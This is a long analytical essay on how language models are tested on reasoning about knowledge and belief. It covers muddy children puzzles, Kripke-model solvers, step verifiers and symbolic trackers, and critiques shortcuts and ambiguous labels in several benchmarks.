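The bound in the announcement can be any number from 1 to the number of muddy agents. With ten agents, there are 55 combinations of bound and number of muddy agents in which agent 0 can be muddy and 45 in which she can be clean, for 100 puzzles in total. Under the formula for full visibility, the muddy agents find out their state one round before the clean ones. So at the pivotal round, somebody has already claimed to know their state if agent 0 is clean, but nobody has if she is muddy.

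A one-line rule gets all 100 right by answering "No" if anyone has already said that they know, and "Yes" otherwise. It does not use the bound, the round number or anything that agent 0 sees.

The prompt doesn't identify the round as pivotal, and there is no evidence that GPT-5 or any other model used the rule. But a model could get a perfect score by using it, so a perfect score isn't evidence that the model applied the standard formula, let alone that it tracked possible worlds. Gabay and colleagues chose the pivotal round to guard against superficial cues, but under full visibility that choice introduced one.

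Also asking about the round before the pivotal one would solve this. In the earlier example, all ten agents are muddy and hear that at least eight are. In both round 2 and round 3, agent 0 sees nine muddy faces and has heard only "I don't know" from everybody. The right reply is "I don't know" in round 2 and "Yes" in round 3, and she can tell the difference only by comparing the number of rounds with the bound and the number of muddy faces she sees. The one-line rule gives the wrong answer in round 2, and so does copying the previous reply in round 3. To get credit only for answering both correctly, a model would need at least the formula. It would also have to recognise when the agent does not know, which the benchmark never tests.

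With partial views, the one-line rule nearly always gives "No", because some agents can see themselves and say in round 1 that they know. Always answering "No" scores 0.29, and GPT-5-nano scores 0.28 on the classic stories, so it may be answering "No" almost every time. However, a model that replied "I don't know" to five puzzles in six and got the sixth right would also score 0.29.

### Does the drop show pattern matching?

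*Beyond Memorization* argues that solving a puzzle from first principles takes the same procedure for full and partial views: list the possible worlds and delete those that the answers rule out. A model that did this should handle both. The four models handle only the kind that is common in print, so Gabay and colleagues infer that they depend on familiar structure and have limited ability to deduce what agents know.

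The argument's weak point is that puzzles without full visibility take more work, even if the procedure is the same. With full visibility, anyone who understands the puzzle can replace the list of worlds with a comparison of a few numbers, as the benchmark's own solver does. A mathematician who had just proved the formula would also answer the full-visibility puzzles instantly and make mistakes on the others. We should expect the drop from a model that matches patterns, but also from one that derives its answers and loses its place in a long derivation.

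The derivations are long. In the ten-child puzzle described earlier, child 0 sees one clean face, so at most one of the four children she cannot see, herself included, is clean. That leaves her five possible worlds. To test them by brute force, she has to work out what each of the nine other children would have said in each world in both rounds. That is 90 judgements, each of which depends on what that child sees and which worlds that child considers possible. Reasoning from child 3's answer is shorter, but child 0 first has to notice that child 3 is the one to think about.

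Agent 0 also has to read the views of the nine other children from a grid of a hundred zeros and ones. The prompt describes in words what she sees, but not what the others see. A model that misread a row would get the puzzle wrong even if its reasoning about knowledge was sound.

The models cannot have been reciting stored solutions word for word, because with full visibility they did as well or nearly as well on stories that had never appeared in print, whereas in earlier studies changing names and numbers was enough to lower scores. The answer format was the same throughout, so it cannot explain why the four models failed. The bound of eight and the third round probably do not explain the failures by themselves either. GPT-5 also solved the full-view puzzles that combine them, though there are only two of these among the 100 in each story.

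The length of the derivation also can't explain the differences between stories. The classic and new stories contain the same 100 partial-view problems, yet GPT-5 scored 0.34 on the classic stories and 0.56 on the new ones. The wording must have affected its replies. This gap is better evidence against pure derivation than the overall drop.

GPT-5 did worse on the classic stories, but it is unclear why. Gabay and colleagues suggest that the stories' resemblance to the standard puzzle misled it. GPT-5-nano did better on the classic stories, and they take this to mean that it relies on recognisable templates. Both accounts are plausible, but together they can explain a difference in either direction, so these results are weak evidence for either.

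Stories also differ in ways other than familiarity. *Normative Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ozeki, Ando and colleagues, 2025) tested language models on inferences about what is certain or possible, using content that fitted common sense, content that contradicted it, and made-up words. Content affected the models' judgements even when the logical form was the same. So GPT-5 might do better on a story about gymnasts than on one about muddy children for reasons unrelated to how famous the puzzle is.

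One such reason applies to the partial-view puzzles, where the random matrix lets some of the other agents see themselves. This is plausible in the Olympic Games and Health Screening stories, where your own name could be on the sheet, and in Safety Inspection, where the lanyard hangs round your own neck, but it makes no sense for foreheads, eye colours or hats. In the ten-child puzzle, child 5 sees only herself and says in round 1 that she knows. This would be impossible under the usual rule that no child can see her own forehead, so a model that kept to that rule might well reply "I don't know".

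This explanation is easy to check. In the Singing Contest the stickers are on the singers' backs, so GPT-5 should do worse there than on the other new stories. Another check is to generate matrices in which nobody sees themselves. If the gap between classic and new stories then closes, GPT-5 was carrying over one particular assumption from the familiar puzzle, which would be a much more specific finding than a general reliance on patterns. (Whether the prompt fixes a single correct label in the first place is a separate dispute.)

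### Puzzles that would separate the two

The benchmark lacks short, unfamiliar puzzles. If models failed on these, the length of the derivation would not be the problem. Length would probably be the problem if models solved them but scored gradually lower as the puzzles got longer.

One way to make such puzzles is to keep full visibility and change the announcement. For example, the father could say that an even number of children are muddy. This announcement, from Gierasimczuk and Szymanik, lets every child know in round 1 whether they are muddy. The derivation takes one line, but a model that applies the standard solution would start counting rounds and reply "I don't know".

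Another way is to keep partial visibility and use fewer agents. In the earlier example with three agents, the standard formula gives the wrong result when agents 1 and 2 are muddy, because it predicts that agent 1 will find out a round too early. Asked about her in round 1, a model that applies the formula will answer "Yes", and one that derives the answer will reply "I don't know". This kind of puzzle is useful because the wrong answer is evidence that the model used the formula. In the partial-view puzzles of Gabay and colleagues, agent 0 often can't count the muddy agents, so the formula gives her no definite answer and the errors don't show whether a model tried to use it.

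Beyer and Reed separated these factors in *Lexical Recall or Logical Reasoning*, using a set of 4,290 grid puzzles. One part of the set disguises the wording of two well-known puzzles, and the other contains new puzzles in 42 sizes and 12 levels of difficulty. A solver could likewise sort puzzles about knowledge by the number of rounds, the number of agents, or how many worlds each answer removes. Gabay and colleagues left out the first two rounds, which they found too easy, but those are the partial-view puzzles most useful for this purpose.

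They suggest that future work also test models that can keep their records in an external memory. If a model then succeeds, it must have understood what to track, so its earlier failures came from errors in record-keeping.

### What reasoning training changes

Developers train recent models by reinforcement learning to reason at length before they reply. This training should help if partial views are hard mainly because the derivation is long. The 2026 evidence comes mostly from belief tests similar to the Sally-Anne story, and the labels in these tests don't come from a Kripke-model solver. The evidence seems contradictory at first.

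Gong and colleagues compared five reasoning models with four non-reasoning models on three such tests and found no consistent advantage for the reasoning models. On HiToM, OpenAI's o3 outscored GPT-4o (74.7% to 60.7%), but DeepSeek-R1 scored lower than DeepSeek-V3 (54.9% to 69.4%). On ToMATO, a test based on conversations, the non-reasoning model scored higher in every comparison. More reasoning effort also seemed to lower scores. On HiToM, o3 scored 83.8% at its lowest effort setting and 69.3% at its highest. They conclude that long deliberation hurts performance on tasks about other minds.

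But the researchers limited the models' output to 2,048 tokens wherever they could. Tokens are the short pieces of text that a language model produces one at a time. In English they average about four characters, so the limit is roughly 8,000 characters. DeepSeek-R1's errors on HiToM are concentrated in replies of 8,000 to 10,000 characters. Many of those replies probably reached the limit before giving an answer.

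The same suspicion applies to their most striking result. When they stopped Qwen3-8B's thinking after 1,500 tokens and made it answer, its HiToM score rose from 48.1% to 70.6%. They take this as evidence for moderate reasoning, but the score would also have risen if the model had been running out of tokens before answering. Running the partial-view puzzles at several thinking budgets, with no limit that cuts off the reply, would be an easy way to test whether length is the obstacle there.

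Zhong, Lai and colleagues (2026) provide more favourable evidence in *From Shortcuts to Reasoning*. They found that questions about beliefs in existing datasets are especially prone to shortcuts, then trained models on four datasets without such shortcuts. Reinforcement learning with written reasoning beat ordinary training on example answers by 10% on complex higher-order questions. It also beat reinforcement learning without written reasoning by an average of 7%, so the benefit came from combining the two. These results support the idea that practice in working through nested beliefs helps, but they don't show that the models learned a procedure that would carry over to a new pattern of who sees whom.

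In *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, De Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026) ran the same Claude model with thinking on and off. They wrote new versions of simple belief stories, with small changes designed to make a model fail if it relies on the usual plot. Claude scored 10 of 14 points with thinking and 7 without. They attribute the improvement to the model more reliably finding solutions it could already reach, not to a new kind of reasoning. The comparison can't settle whether that explanation is right, because the sample is very small and the model has had the same training whether thinking is on or off.

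The stories that Claude failed are more informative than its total score. In one, Adu puts a flower on a chest and goes to school. While he is away, Lin moves the flower onto a suitcase and leaves too. Adu comes back, and the question is where he will look for the flower. It is in plain view on the suitcase, so he should see it when he looks around the room. With thinking on, Claude called the story a "classic false belief task" and answered that Adu would look on the chest. None of the models earned any points on this story.

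De Haan and colleagues think the models fail because the solution requires picturing the room. That may be part of the reason, but nothing in Claude's published reasoning summary suggests that it considered what Adu would see on his return. Claude noted that he had missed the move, named the familiar test and gave that test's usual answer. Such summaries don't always show accurately how a model reached its answer, but this one fits pattern matching very well, and Claude had every opportunity to derive the answer instead.

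## Can a solver show where a language model goes wrong?

Claude gave the wrong answer to the story about Adu and the flower, but the answer alone doesn't show where its reasoning failed. To answer this kind of question, a language model has to pick out the people, objects and events that matter, track where things are and who saw them get there as the story unfolds, and then work out what the person in the question knows or believes. Claude's mistake was probably in the tracking, since it didn't update what Adu could see once he was back in the room.

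Most tests grade only the final answer, which depends on reading the problem, tracking what each agent knows and drawing a conclusion, and which can be right by luck. If a solver does some of this work, any remaining errors must come from the part left to the language model. A solver can also supply labels for the intermediate steps.

### When the language model only has to read

Tang and Belle left only the reading to GPT-3.5 when they had it translate *MindGames* problems into SMCDEL code. Here is how code compares with direct answers on the same 200 test problems, with and without training:

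| What GPT-3.5 wrote | Training | Usable output | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| The answer | none | 99.5% | 58% |
| Code | none | 78% | 49% |
| The answer | 150 answers | 100% | 76% |
| Code | 150 programs | 94.5% | 91% |

Code that doesn't run counts as "I don't know", which is never correct here, so the 49% score before training is not the same as guessing. Before training, 156 of the 200 programs ran, and 98 of those (63%) gave the right answer. After training, 189 ran, and 182 of those (96%) gave the right answer.

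Even these figures overstate the translations' accuracy, because a program can misstate the story and still give the right answer. If GPT-3.5 had written `OBS Agenta:2 Agentb:1,2` for the problem about Karl and Hyacinth, the program would wrongly let Hyacinth see her own forehead. The answer would still be "entailment", because the hypothesis is about what Karl knows and the error doesn't change what he sees.

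If a faulty program has an even chance of giving the right answer, only about 40 of the 156 programs that ran before training were faithful. The other 116 would have produced about 58 right answers by luck. After training, about 175 of the 189 would be faithful and 14 faulty, twice the number that gave wrong answers. This is a rough estimate, but a tester could replace it with a count. *MindGames* includes reference code for every problem, so the tester could run many questions, rather than just one, through both the model's program and the reference program. Asking whether Hyacinth knows whether she is muddy right after the first announcement would expose the extra `2`, because she always knows in the faulty program but doesn't know in the correct one if both agents are muddy.

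Training on programs beat training on answers by 15 points, which suggests that GPT-3.5 had more trouble with tracking and concluding than with reading. This calls for caution, because a program gives the model much more to learn from than a single word, and because *MindGames* stories come from a few templates, so translating one is a bit like filling in a form. The untrained model's poor code is even harder to interpret, since GPT-3.5 may have misunderstood the stories, or understood them but not known SMCDEL's notation, which few people use.

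The training programs can also contain the fault described earlier, in which the observation line of a card problem assigns one person's cards to another. A language model that learned to copy this fault would score well, because the labels come from the same line.

### A tracker in place of a Kripke model

A test of false beliefs doesn't need a general-purpose solver. *Explore Theory-of-Mind* (Sclar, Yu and colleagues, 2024) describes ExploreToM, a program that builds stories out of simple actions such as entering a room, moving an object or telling someone something. After each action, a hand-written tracker updates three records: the facts, what each person believes about the facts, and what each person thinks each of the others believes.

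Take the sentence "Beth left the kitchen." The tracker checks that Beth is in the kitchen, since otherwise she can't leave it, and then makes these changes:

- **Facts.** Beth is no longer in the kitchen. Everything else stays where it was.
- **First-order beliefs.** Everyone who was in the kitchen, including Beth, believes that she is no longer there. Everyone else believes that she still is.
- **Second-order beliefs.** Those who were in the kitchen believe that the others there know she has left, and that people elsewhere think she is still there. People elsewhere assume that nothing has happened.

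In earlier generators, if two people saw the same event, each knew that the other had seen it. ExploreToM can also handle secret witnesses. For example, if Beth salts an apple in the kitchen while Diane watches on a security camera, Diane learns about the salt, but Beth doesn't learn that Diane knows.

| Statement | Diane isn't watching | Diane watches in secret |
|---|---|---|
| Diane believes that the apple is salted | false | true |
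| Diane believes that Beth believes it is salted | false | true |
| Beth believes that Diane believes it is salted | false | false |

In the reverse case, a person is in the room but looking at their phone. They don't learn about the salt, but Beth thinks they do.

The general method for computing how an event changes beliefs, a product update with an event model, could produce the same answers. The tracker is simpler, but it stops at second-order beliefs. With four people, each fact takes 1 + 4 + 16 = 21 entries: the fact itself, four beliefs about it, and sixteen beliefs about those beliefs. Third-order beliefs would add 64 more. A Kripke model needs only one relation per person for any depth of nesting.

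The tracker also stores a separate belief about each fact, so it can't store a belief that connects two facts. It can solve the Sally-Anne story, but not the muddy children puzzle. In that puzzle, Bob knows after the father's announcement that he or Alice is muddy. This belief connects a fact about his face with a fact about hers, so the tracker can't store it, and without it the tracker can't work out what Bob learns from Alice's answer.

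Finally, somebody has to write the rules for each action and each order of belief, and those rules can be wrong. Under the printed rule for leaving the kitchen, everyone elsewhere believed Beth was in the kitchen and still does. But if Diane last saw Beth in the garden and doesn't know Beth went into the kitchen, Diane should still believe Beth is in the garden. The printed formula may be shorthand for "their beliefs don't change", which would be correct. The product update gets this right automatically, because an agent who thinks nothing has happened keeps the beliefs she had.

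Sclar and colleagues use fewer rules by letting similar actions share one. For example, peeling an apple and covering it in chocolate both visibly change the apple, so they have the same effect on beliefs. A language model supplies the different actions that each rule covers.

Human agreement with the tracker's answers was 99% on 100 questions about twelve of these bare stories. A language model then rewrote stories in more natural prose, one action at a time, while another language model checked that the tracked beliefs still held. On 100 questions about twelve rewritten stories, agreement fell to 89%. The tracker's rules hadn't changed, so the rewriting had probably made some stories ambiguous or added something new. Translation errors can therefore enter a test before the tested model reads the story. Sclar and colleagues use the bare stories for testing and the rewritten ones for training.

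### Questions about belief that only need tracking

The tracker can also identify questions that look like tests of belief but aren't. If everybody in the story knows where the apple is, "Where does Anne think the apple is?" has the same answer as "Where is the apple?" Sclar and colleagues call a question interesting if asking it about a different character would change the answer; a model can answer the others just by tracking what happens in the story.

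The language models did worse on the questions that need only tracking:

| Language model | Answer depends on the person | Answer is the same for everyone |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58% | 37% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 49% | 31% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 45% | 26% |

These scores are from December 2024, and all three models are long out of date. Sclar and colleagues conclude that the models couldn't reliably keep track of facts, let alone people's beliefs about them.

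However, these stories are not a random sample, because ExploreToM builds each one a few actions at a time, tests the language model after each addition, and favours extending the stories the model gets wrong. This is how GPT-4o scored as low as 9% on one group of stories, and Llama 0% on another. The search is good at finding weaknesses, but it doesn't measure how often they matter. If a model fails most easily at tracking, the search will favour stories that are hard to track, and the gap in the table will be larger than it would be on ordinary stories.

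Another problem with picking stories at random is that questions about beliefs will mostly test whether the language model can track an object's location. Sclar and colleagues generated 1,000 random stories in which two to four people enter, leave and move objects. In at least 78% of the stories, every question about beliefs had the same answer for everyone. Among individual questions, 91% to 95% had the same answer for everyone.

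Tracking isn't the whole difficulty, though. Sclar and colleagues trained five copies of Llama 3.1 8B on the same number of stories, varying the share that had at least one question whose answer differed between characters. Only copies trained on a large share of these stories did well on ToMi, the older false-belief test. If poor tracking had been the only problem, practice on tracking should have helped just as much.

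### Marking every step

ExploreToM grades answers to questions about a story, while *DEL-ToM* (Wu, Xie and colleagues, 2025) uses a simulator to grade the reasoning that leads to an answer. In one of its stories, John, Mary and Alice enter the kitchen, John puts some chocolate in a drawer, John leaves, and Mary moves the chocolate to the table. The question is where Mary thinks John thinks the chocolate is. The labels for the four steps are "unknown", "drawer", "drawer" and "drawer". If a language model writes "table" at step four, we know it went wrong there by treating John as if he knew about a move he didn't see.

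Wu and colleagues generated 20,000 stories in the style of HiToM, the test with beliefs up to the fourth order. GPT-4o-mini reasoned through them step by step, and the simulator marked each step right or wrong. They used these marks to train a verifier, a version of Llama 3.1 8B that scores each reasoning step. Unlike the simulator, the verifier can work from an English story alone.

To use it, they have a language model reason through the same question many times. The verifier scores each attempt, and the answer with the highest total score wins. These are the average scores on HiToM:

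| Language model | Attempts | Without the verifier | With the verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2-3B | 1,024 | 47.4% | 81.0% |
| Qwen3-4B | 1,024 | 75.1% | 84.5% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 1,024 | 44.3% | 60.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 4 | 83.5% | 90.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 4 | 75.0% | 93.5% |

The preprint by Wu and colleagues has the same figures for the Llama and Qwen models. The version published at the EMNLP conference in November 2025 adds the GPT models. GPT-4o-mini gains a lot from only four attempts, perhaps because the verifier learned from that model's mistakes.

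A simple calculation shows why picking among attempts can help so much. If a language model gets each step right with probability $q$, independently of the others, it gets all $K$ steps right with probability $q^K$. For $q = 0.9$ and $K = 16$, that is only 18.5%. Taking the most common answer doesn't help. If there are five possible answers and the failed attempts are spread evenly over the four wrong ones, each wrong answer gets 20.4% of the votes and beats the right one. But a perfect verifier needs only one flawless attempt among $N$, and the probability of getting one is

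$$1 - (1 - q^K)^N.$$

This is 56% for four attempts and 96% for sixteen. On this account, Llama 3.2-3B can do each step but rarely gets through a whole story without a mistake.

The real verifier judges 99.2% of steps correctly when the question is where the object is, but only 79.9% for fourth-order beliefs. At that rate, it would misjudge about three steps in a sixteen-step story. A learned verifier can make the same mistake it is meant to catch, as in an example Wu and colleagues give from a smaller version. After Alexander leaves the room, Elizabeth moves some asparagus to a green bucket while Charlotte watches. The language model wrote that Charlotte now thinks Alexander thinks Elizabeth thinks the asparagus is in the green bucket. The verifier marked this as right, though Alexander wasn't there to see the move.

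The 81.0% is also somewhat inflated. An attempt's overall score can be the score of its last step, or the lowest, average or product of all its step scores. Wu and colleagues report results for the best of these rules "for each instance". If an instance is a question, choosing the rule requires knowing the answer. If it is a language model or an order of belief, they still chose the rule using the test results. The scores differ by multiples of 2.5 points, which suggests 40 questions per order. A gain of 33.6 points over 200 questions is too large to be luck, but small differences between orders could be.

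The verifier was less helpful on the psychologist Michal Kosinski's hand-written stories, which differ from its training stories. Qwen3-4B improved from 84.4% to 89.4%. Qwen3-0.6B improved from 21.0% to 27.5% overall, but got slightly worse on the false-belief stories.

Step labels also depend on the rules used to produce them. In the worked example in Wu and colleagues' prompt, Liam publicly claims that some celery is in a white bathtub. Under the prompt's rules, a speaker expects listeners to believe such a claim, so Liam now thinks that Chloe thinks the celery is in the bathtub. Owen hears the claim too, but the rules let public speech change only first- and second-order beliefs, so he still thinks that Liam thinks that Chloe thinks it is in a green bucket. In a Kripke model, a public claim that everyone is known to accept would change beliefs at every depth, but a language model that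 reasoned this way would be marked wrong.

Wu and colleagues use the step labels mainly to train and test the verifier. A tester could also use them to find which events cause the most mistakes, by recording the first wrong step in each attempt and counting how often it follows an unseen move, a departure, a conversation or an irrelevant remark.

### Giving the language model a checked record of events

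In *Algorithmic Primitives of Theory of Mind Benchmarks*, Yi, Zhu and colleagues (2026) have a program do the tracking and leave the conclusion to the language model, the opposite of Tang and Belle's approach. Their method, PDDL-MIND, is named after the Planning Domain Definition Language, a notation that describes each action by what must be true before it and what it changes.

A language model first translates the opening situation into this notation. It then translates the events, using a small fixed vocabulary of actions such as moving, opening, grabbing and telling. A program carries out the actions in order and skips any that are impossible. After each action, it lists where the person is and what they have seen and heard so far. The language model is then given this record and answers the question.

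Yi and colleagues tested GPT-4o on three sets of questions. MMToM-QA is about one person's actions around a home, MuMa-ToM is about several people acting and talking, and FanToM is about conversations that people join and leave.

| What GPT-4o had to work with | MMToM-QA | MuMa-ToM | FanToM |
|---|---|---|---|
| The story, reasoning step by step | 61.4% | 41.8% | 45.3% |
| Its own list of actions, without verification | 77.4% | 79.6% | 74.7% |
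| The list and the states computed by the program | 88.3% | 88.8% | 80.0% |
| Human score from earlier papers | 82.5% | 93.5% | 87.5% |

(The first FanToM score is for a slightly different mix of questions, on which the full method scores 78.5%.)

Yi and colleagues conclude that models lose points on these tests mostly through poor reading and tracking, and that little of the difficulty lies in reasoning about beliefs. The program's states add 5 to 11 points, but the larger gain comes before the program computes anything. On MuMa-ToM, having GPT-4o write out the actions accounted for 38 of the 47 points gained. GPT-4o did that translation itself, so it could read the stories, but it did better when reading was a separate task with a fixed vocabulary, which also indicated what to pay attention to.

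It also matters where we draw the line between tracking and reasoning about beliefs. PDDL-MIND has no term for belief, but its record lists what each person has seen. In the Sally-Anne story, most of what you need to answer the question is that Sally saw the marble go into the basket and didn't see it move. A psychologist might say that working this out is the test. If we count it as tracking, the story requires hardly any reasoning about beliefs.

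The MMToM-QA average also combines two very different results. On questions about beliefs, GPT-4o already scored 85.3% from the story alone and rose to 91.0%. On questions about goals, it rose from 43.5% to 85.7%. So most of the improvement in the average has little to do with beliefs, and a Kripke-model solver couldn't have labelled the goal questions.

Yi and colleagues inspected 40 questions that GPT-4o still got wrong with the full method, 20 from MMToM-QA and 20 from MuMa-ToM. In 13 cases the record was wrong or incomplete. In the other 27 it was right, but GPT-4o drew the wrong conclusion. Since the full method fails on about 12% of questions, they estimate that it would still fail on about 8% with perfect reading and tracking. With only 40 cases, the share of failures due to wrong conclusions could be anywhere from about half to four fifths.

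One of the 13 is about David, who walks to a kitchen cabinet, opens it and closes it again. GPT-4o's translation treated the cabinet as a place, so when David "moved" there, the program presumably recorded him as having left the kitchen. It then rejected the next action, opening the cabinet in the kitchen, and the record ended with no sign that he had looked in any cabinet. In another story, GPT-4o wrote that Karen moved from the kitchen to the fridge, but it had not declared the fridge a place. The program skipped the impossible move, and the rest of the record was correct. Skipping impossible actions can therefore repair a bad translation or make it worse, so a tester should at least check which actions the program skipped.

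Karen's story is one of the 27. She opens and closes the fridge, then opens the microwave, sees a bag of chips inside, and closes it. The question is whether she has been trying to get the chips or a remote control. The expected answer is the remote control, because she left the chips there. GPT-4o noted this but still chose the chips. This is a real reasoning error, but again it is about what Karen wants rather than what she believes. We can't tell from the count of 27 how many were mistakes about knowledge or belief.

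### Splitting up a muddy children puzzle

The same approach could show why a language model fails on a partial view, which the ten-agent puzzles of Gabay and colleagues leave open. The model may have misread the grid of zeros and ones, lost track of the worlds while eliminating them, or misunderstood what it means to know something. The elimination algorithm computes everything needed to distinguish these errors.

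The earlier three-agent example, with 011 as the actual world, is small enough to show how. A tester could ask three separate questions:

| Part | What the language model gets | Correct reply |
|---|---|---|
| Reading | the story in English | the observation matrix and "at least two" |
| Tracking | the matrix, the announcement, and the news that only agent 2 knew in round 1 | 110, 101, 011 and 111 are possible at first, then only 011 |
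| Concluding | the worlds that agent 1 considers possible in round 1: 101, 011 and 111 | agent 1 does not know whether she is muddy |

Each part has its own label, and the tester supplies the correct input for each, so a mistake in one part doesn't affect the next. If a language model passes all three parts but fails the whole puzzle, it has trouble keeping a long chain of reasoning together. If it solves the whole puzzle but fails the tracking part, it has probably found a shortcut, such as the formula for full visibility.

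For ten agents, the tracking part is still long, but an evaluator could divide it again by giving the language model one possible world at a time and asking who would have known in round 1. The solver already computes these answers when it decides which worlds to delete.

### Programs that run but describe a different situation

These methods compare a translation with a reference, or at least with a known answer. Outside a test, often neither is available, and users may be tempted to trust the result if the program runs on the language model's formal description.

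Djaffal, Jamal and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-Generated World Models for Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning*, tested how far that trust is justified by measuring how well five language models turn written descriptions of situations into formal world models. These models are stochastic games rather than Kripke models, and they specify the players, their possible actions, what each player observes and how chance affects the outcome. As with a Kripke model, a program can compute consequences from a stochastic game, but those consequences are only as good as the formal model itself.

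Djaffal and colleagues wrote reference versions of nine simple games by hand. Each language model translated each game three times, for 135 attempts in total. A mechanical audit checked that the results ran and were consistent, for instance that the probabilities of the possible outcomes added up to one. Of the 135 attempts, 134 passed the audit, but only 28 of those matched the reference exactly, even after the researchers allowed for different names and looked only three moves ahead. The average agreement was 0.366 on a scale from 0 to 1.

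The language models mostly added things that weren't in the reference. In one game, players choose between two bids, and the instructions forbid inventing others. Claude Opus 5 produced a version with four bids and 101 states. It ran without errors, but any strategy computed from it would be for a different game. An automatic checklist was meant to confirm that each attempt included the important elements and nothing forbidden, but it passed all 135 attempts, including this one.

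The other 106 were not necessarily all wrong, because the comparison penalises a description that divides a situation into finer steps, even if it is accurate. Djaffal and colleagues also ran their evaluation on ten simple cases with hand-written solutions, and three of these scored only 0.68 to 0.78. Claude Opus 5 had the lowest average score of the five models, 0.171, while the much older Llama 3.3 70B scored 0.472. This difference may reflect how much detail each model writes more than how well it understands the games. The researchers also turned reasoning off, so the models had to write each description without working through the situation first.

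Kripke models allow a fairer comparison. If two of them have different numbers of worlds but exactly the same statements about what the agents know are true in both, the difference is harmless. Logicians call such models bisimilar, and a program can check for bisimilarity directly. Djaffal and colleagues plan a similar comparison for their games.

When there is no reference, repeating the translation could help reveal errors. Given the same prompt three times at the least random setting, a language model matched the reference every time in only 4 of the 45 combinations of model and game. If three translations of one story give different answers, at least one is wrong or the story is unclear. Agreement is weaker evidence, since a language model can make the same mistake three times.

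Agreement with the reference varied more between games than between language models, and on two of the nine games it averaged below 0.13. When five language models all depart from the reference on the same game, Djaffal and colleagues think the likely cause is a description that allows several reasonable formal versions, not a weakness in any one language model.

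## When is the solver's answer open to dispute?

A written story can reasonably be formalized in more than one way, which affects the labels as well as the language models' translations. The solver computes what follows from one Kripke model. Whether its answer should count as correct depends on whether the story allows only that Kripke model, whether the agents in it resemble the people in the story, and what the test is meant to measure.

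### Stories that fit more than one Kripke model

Suppose a coin lands heads up, and Alice sees it but Bob does not. Artemov writes that students of epistemic logic normally turn this into a Kripke model with two worlds, heads and tails, which Alice can tell apart and Bob cannot. In that model, Alice knows that Bob does not know how the coin landed, and Bob knows that Alice knows whether it landed heads. Neither follows from the story, because Alice may suspect that Bob peeked, and Bob may not know whether Alice was looking.

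Artemov calls a Kripke model *exact* for a description if the statements true in its actual world are just those that follow from the description. He proves that an exact Kripke model exists only if the description is complete, meaning that it settles every statement about the facts and about what anyone knows, at any depth. The reason is simple. Every statement is either true or false in the actual world of a Kripke model, so a description that leaves even one statement open cannot match it. (Conversely, a complete and consistent description always has an exact Kripke model, though it may be infinite.)

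Most descriptions leave many questions open. With two agents and a single basic statement $m$, the description "$m$ is true" leaves open whether either agent knows it, and "both agents know $m$" leaves open whether the second knows that the first knows. But "it is common knowledge that $m$" settles everything that can be said about $m$ and these two agents.

The standard muddy children puzzle passes Artemov's test. Suppose it is common knowledge that each child knows whether each of the others is muddy, and that no child knows whether they are muddy themselves. Once we add who is actually muddy, the description is complete and the usual Kripke model is exact. But Artemov regards this as a lucky exception. He remarks that the usual solution, given without a proof that the description is complete, is about robots programmed to reason with that particular Kripke model.

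### What if the agents don't know who sees whom?

The three-agent example shows how a hidden assumption can change a label. Agent 0 sees only agent 1, agent 1 sees only agent 2, and agent 2 sees both of the others. All three hear that at least two of them are muddy. In world 011, only agent 2 knows her own status in round 1, and the solver labels agent 1 "Yes" in round 2. Agent 1 can rule out world 101 because agent 0 would have seen there that agent 1 was clean, and so would have known in round 1 that she herself was muddy.

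That step works only if agent 1 knows that agent 0 can see her. If agent 0 might see only agent 2, then in world 101 agent 0 would see one muddy face and be unsure, which fits what she said. World 101 therefore remains possible, so agent 1's correct reply in round 2 is "I don't know".

We can compute labels on this reading by treating who sees whom as something else the agents may be uncertain about. If nobody can see herself, there are $2^6 = 64$ possible observation matrices. Combining each with the four worlds allowed by the announcement gives 256 worlds. Each agent knows her own row of the matrix and the status of everyone she sees. The elimination then runs as before.

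| What the agents know about who sees whom | Agent 1 in round 1 | Agent 1 in round 2 | Agent 1 in round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole matrix is common knowledge | I don't know | Yes | Yes |
| Each knows only her own row, and that nobody sees herself | I don't know | I don't know | Yes |
| Each knows only her own row, and anyone might see herself | I don't know | I don't know | I don't know |

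In the middle row, agent 2's "I know" shows that she sees a clean face, so exactly one agent is clean and it isn't agent 2. Agent 0 sees that agent 1 is muddy, concludes that she is the clean one, and says in round 2 that she knows. If agent 1 were the clean one and agent 0 couldn't see her, agent 0 would still be unsure. Agent 1 can therefore rule out 101, one round later than the solver's label implies.

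In the last row, an agent who says she knows may be looking at herself, and an agent who says she doesn't know may see nobody. Any set of answers therefore fits any world, so agent 1 never finds out whether she is muddy.

### Do the benchmark's prompts settle the matter?

Gabay and colleagues state that exactly one response is correct in each round. Their partial-view prompts show the observation matrix to the language model, which plays agent 0, but they never state in any of these prompts that the other agents know it. The prompts allow the agents to rely only on the round number, the earlier answers and the statuses they observe, and the matrix is not among these. In two of the stories, Olympic Games and Health Screening, each agent receives a private sheet and can't share its contents, so it would be odd if they all knew whose names were on the other sheets.

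The history of answers gives some evidence of whether the children know who sees whom. In the ten-child puzzle described earlier, children 2 and 3 don't know their status in round 1 but do in round 2. They can only have learned it from the round 1 answers, and to do that they needed some idea of who sees whom. A careful reader can therefore infer that these two children know at least part of the matrix. A puzzle in which the same children know in both rounds lacks this clue.

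The label for this puzzle, "Yes" for child 0, is also harder to dispute than it looks. It depends on child 0 inferring that child 3 saw a clean face, and that inference is sound whatever child 3 knows about what the others can see. So child 0 only needs to know which children child 3 can see, which the matrix in the prompt shows.

If the list of permitted information does exclude the matrix, however, the label is wrong. Suppose children 2 and 3 see only child 9, children 4 to 7 see only themselves, and children 1, 8 and 9 see nobody. If children 0 and 9 were the clean ones, every child would have given the printed answers in both rounds, and child 0 would have the same view as in the prompt. Without the matrix she can't rule this out, so she should reply "I don't know".

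"I don't know" is never a correct answer in this benchmark, so the ambiguity can only lower a language model's score. It cannot change the correct answer from "Yes" to "No", because whatever an agent knows in S5 is true. A language model that answers "No" to a puzzle labelled "Yes" is wrong on every reading, but one that replies "I don't know" may have taken the rules literally. The partial-view scores are therefore best read as lower bounds. How much they would rise is unknown, because the paper doesn't report how often the four main models replied "I don't know". GPT-5-nano's score would probably rise the most, since its score on the new stories implies that it gave this reply most of the time.

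The ambiguity probably doesn't explain the whole drop. In the full-view prompts, the gymnasts also get private sheets, and the text doesn't state that every gymnast knows what the other sheets list. The four models still solved nearly all of those puzzles, so they seem to treat that knowledge as shared when the puzzle has its usual form.

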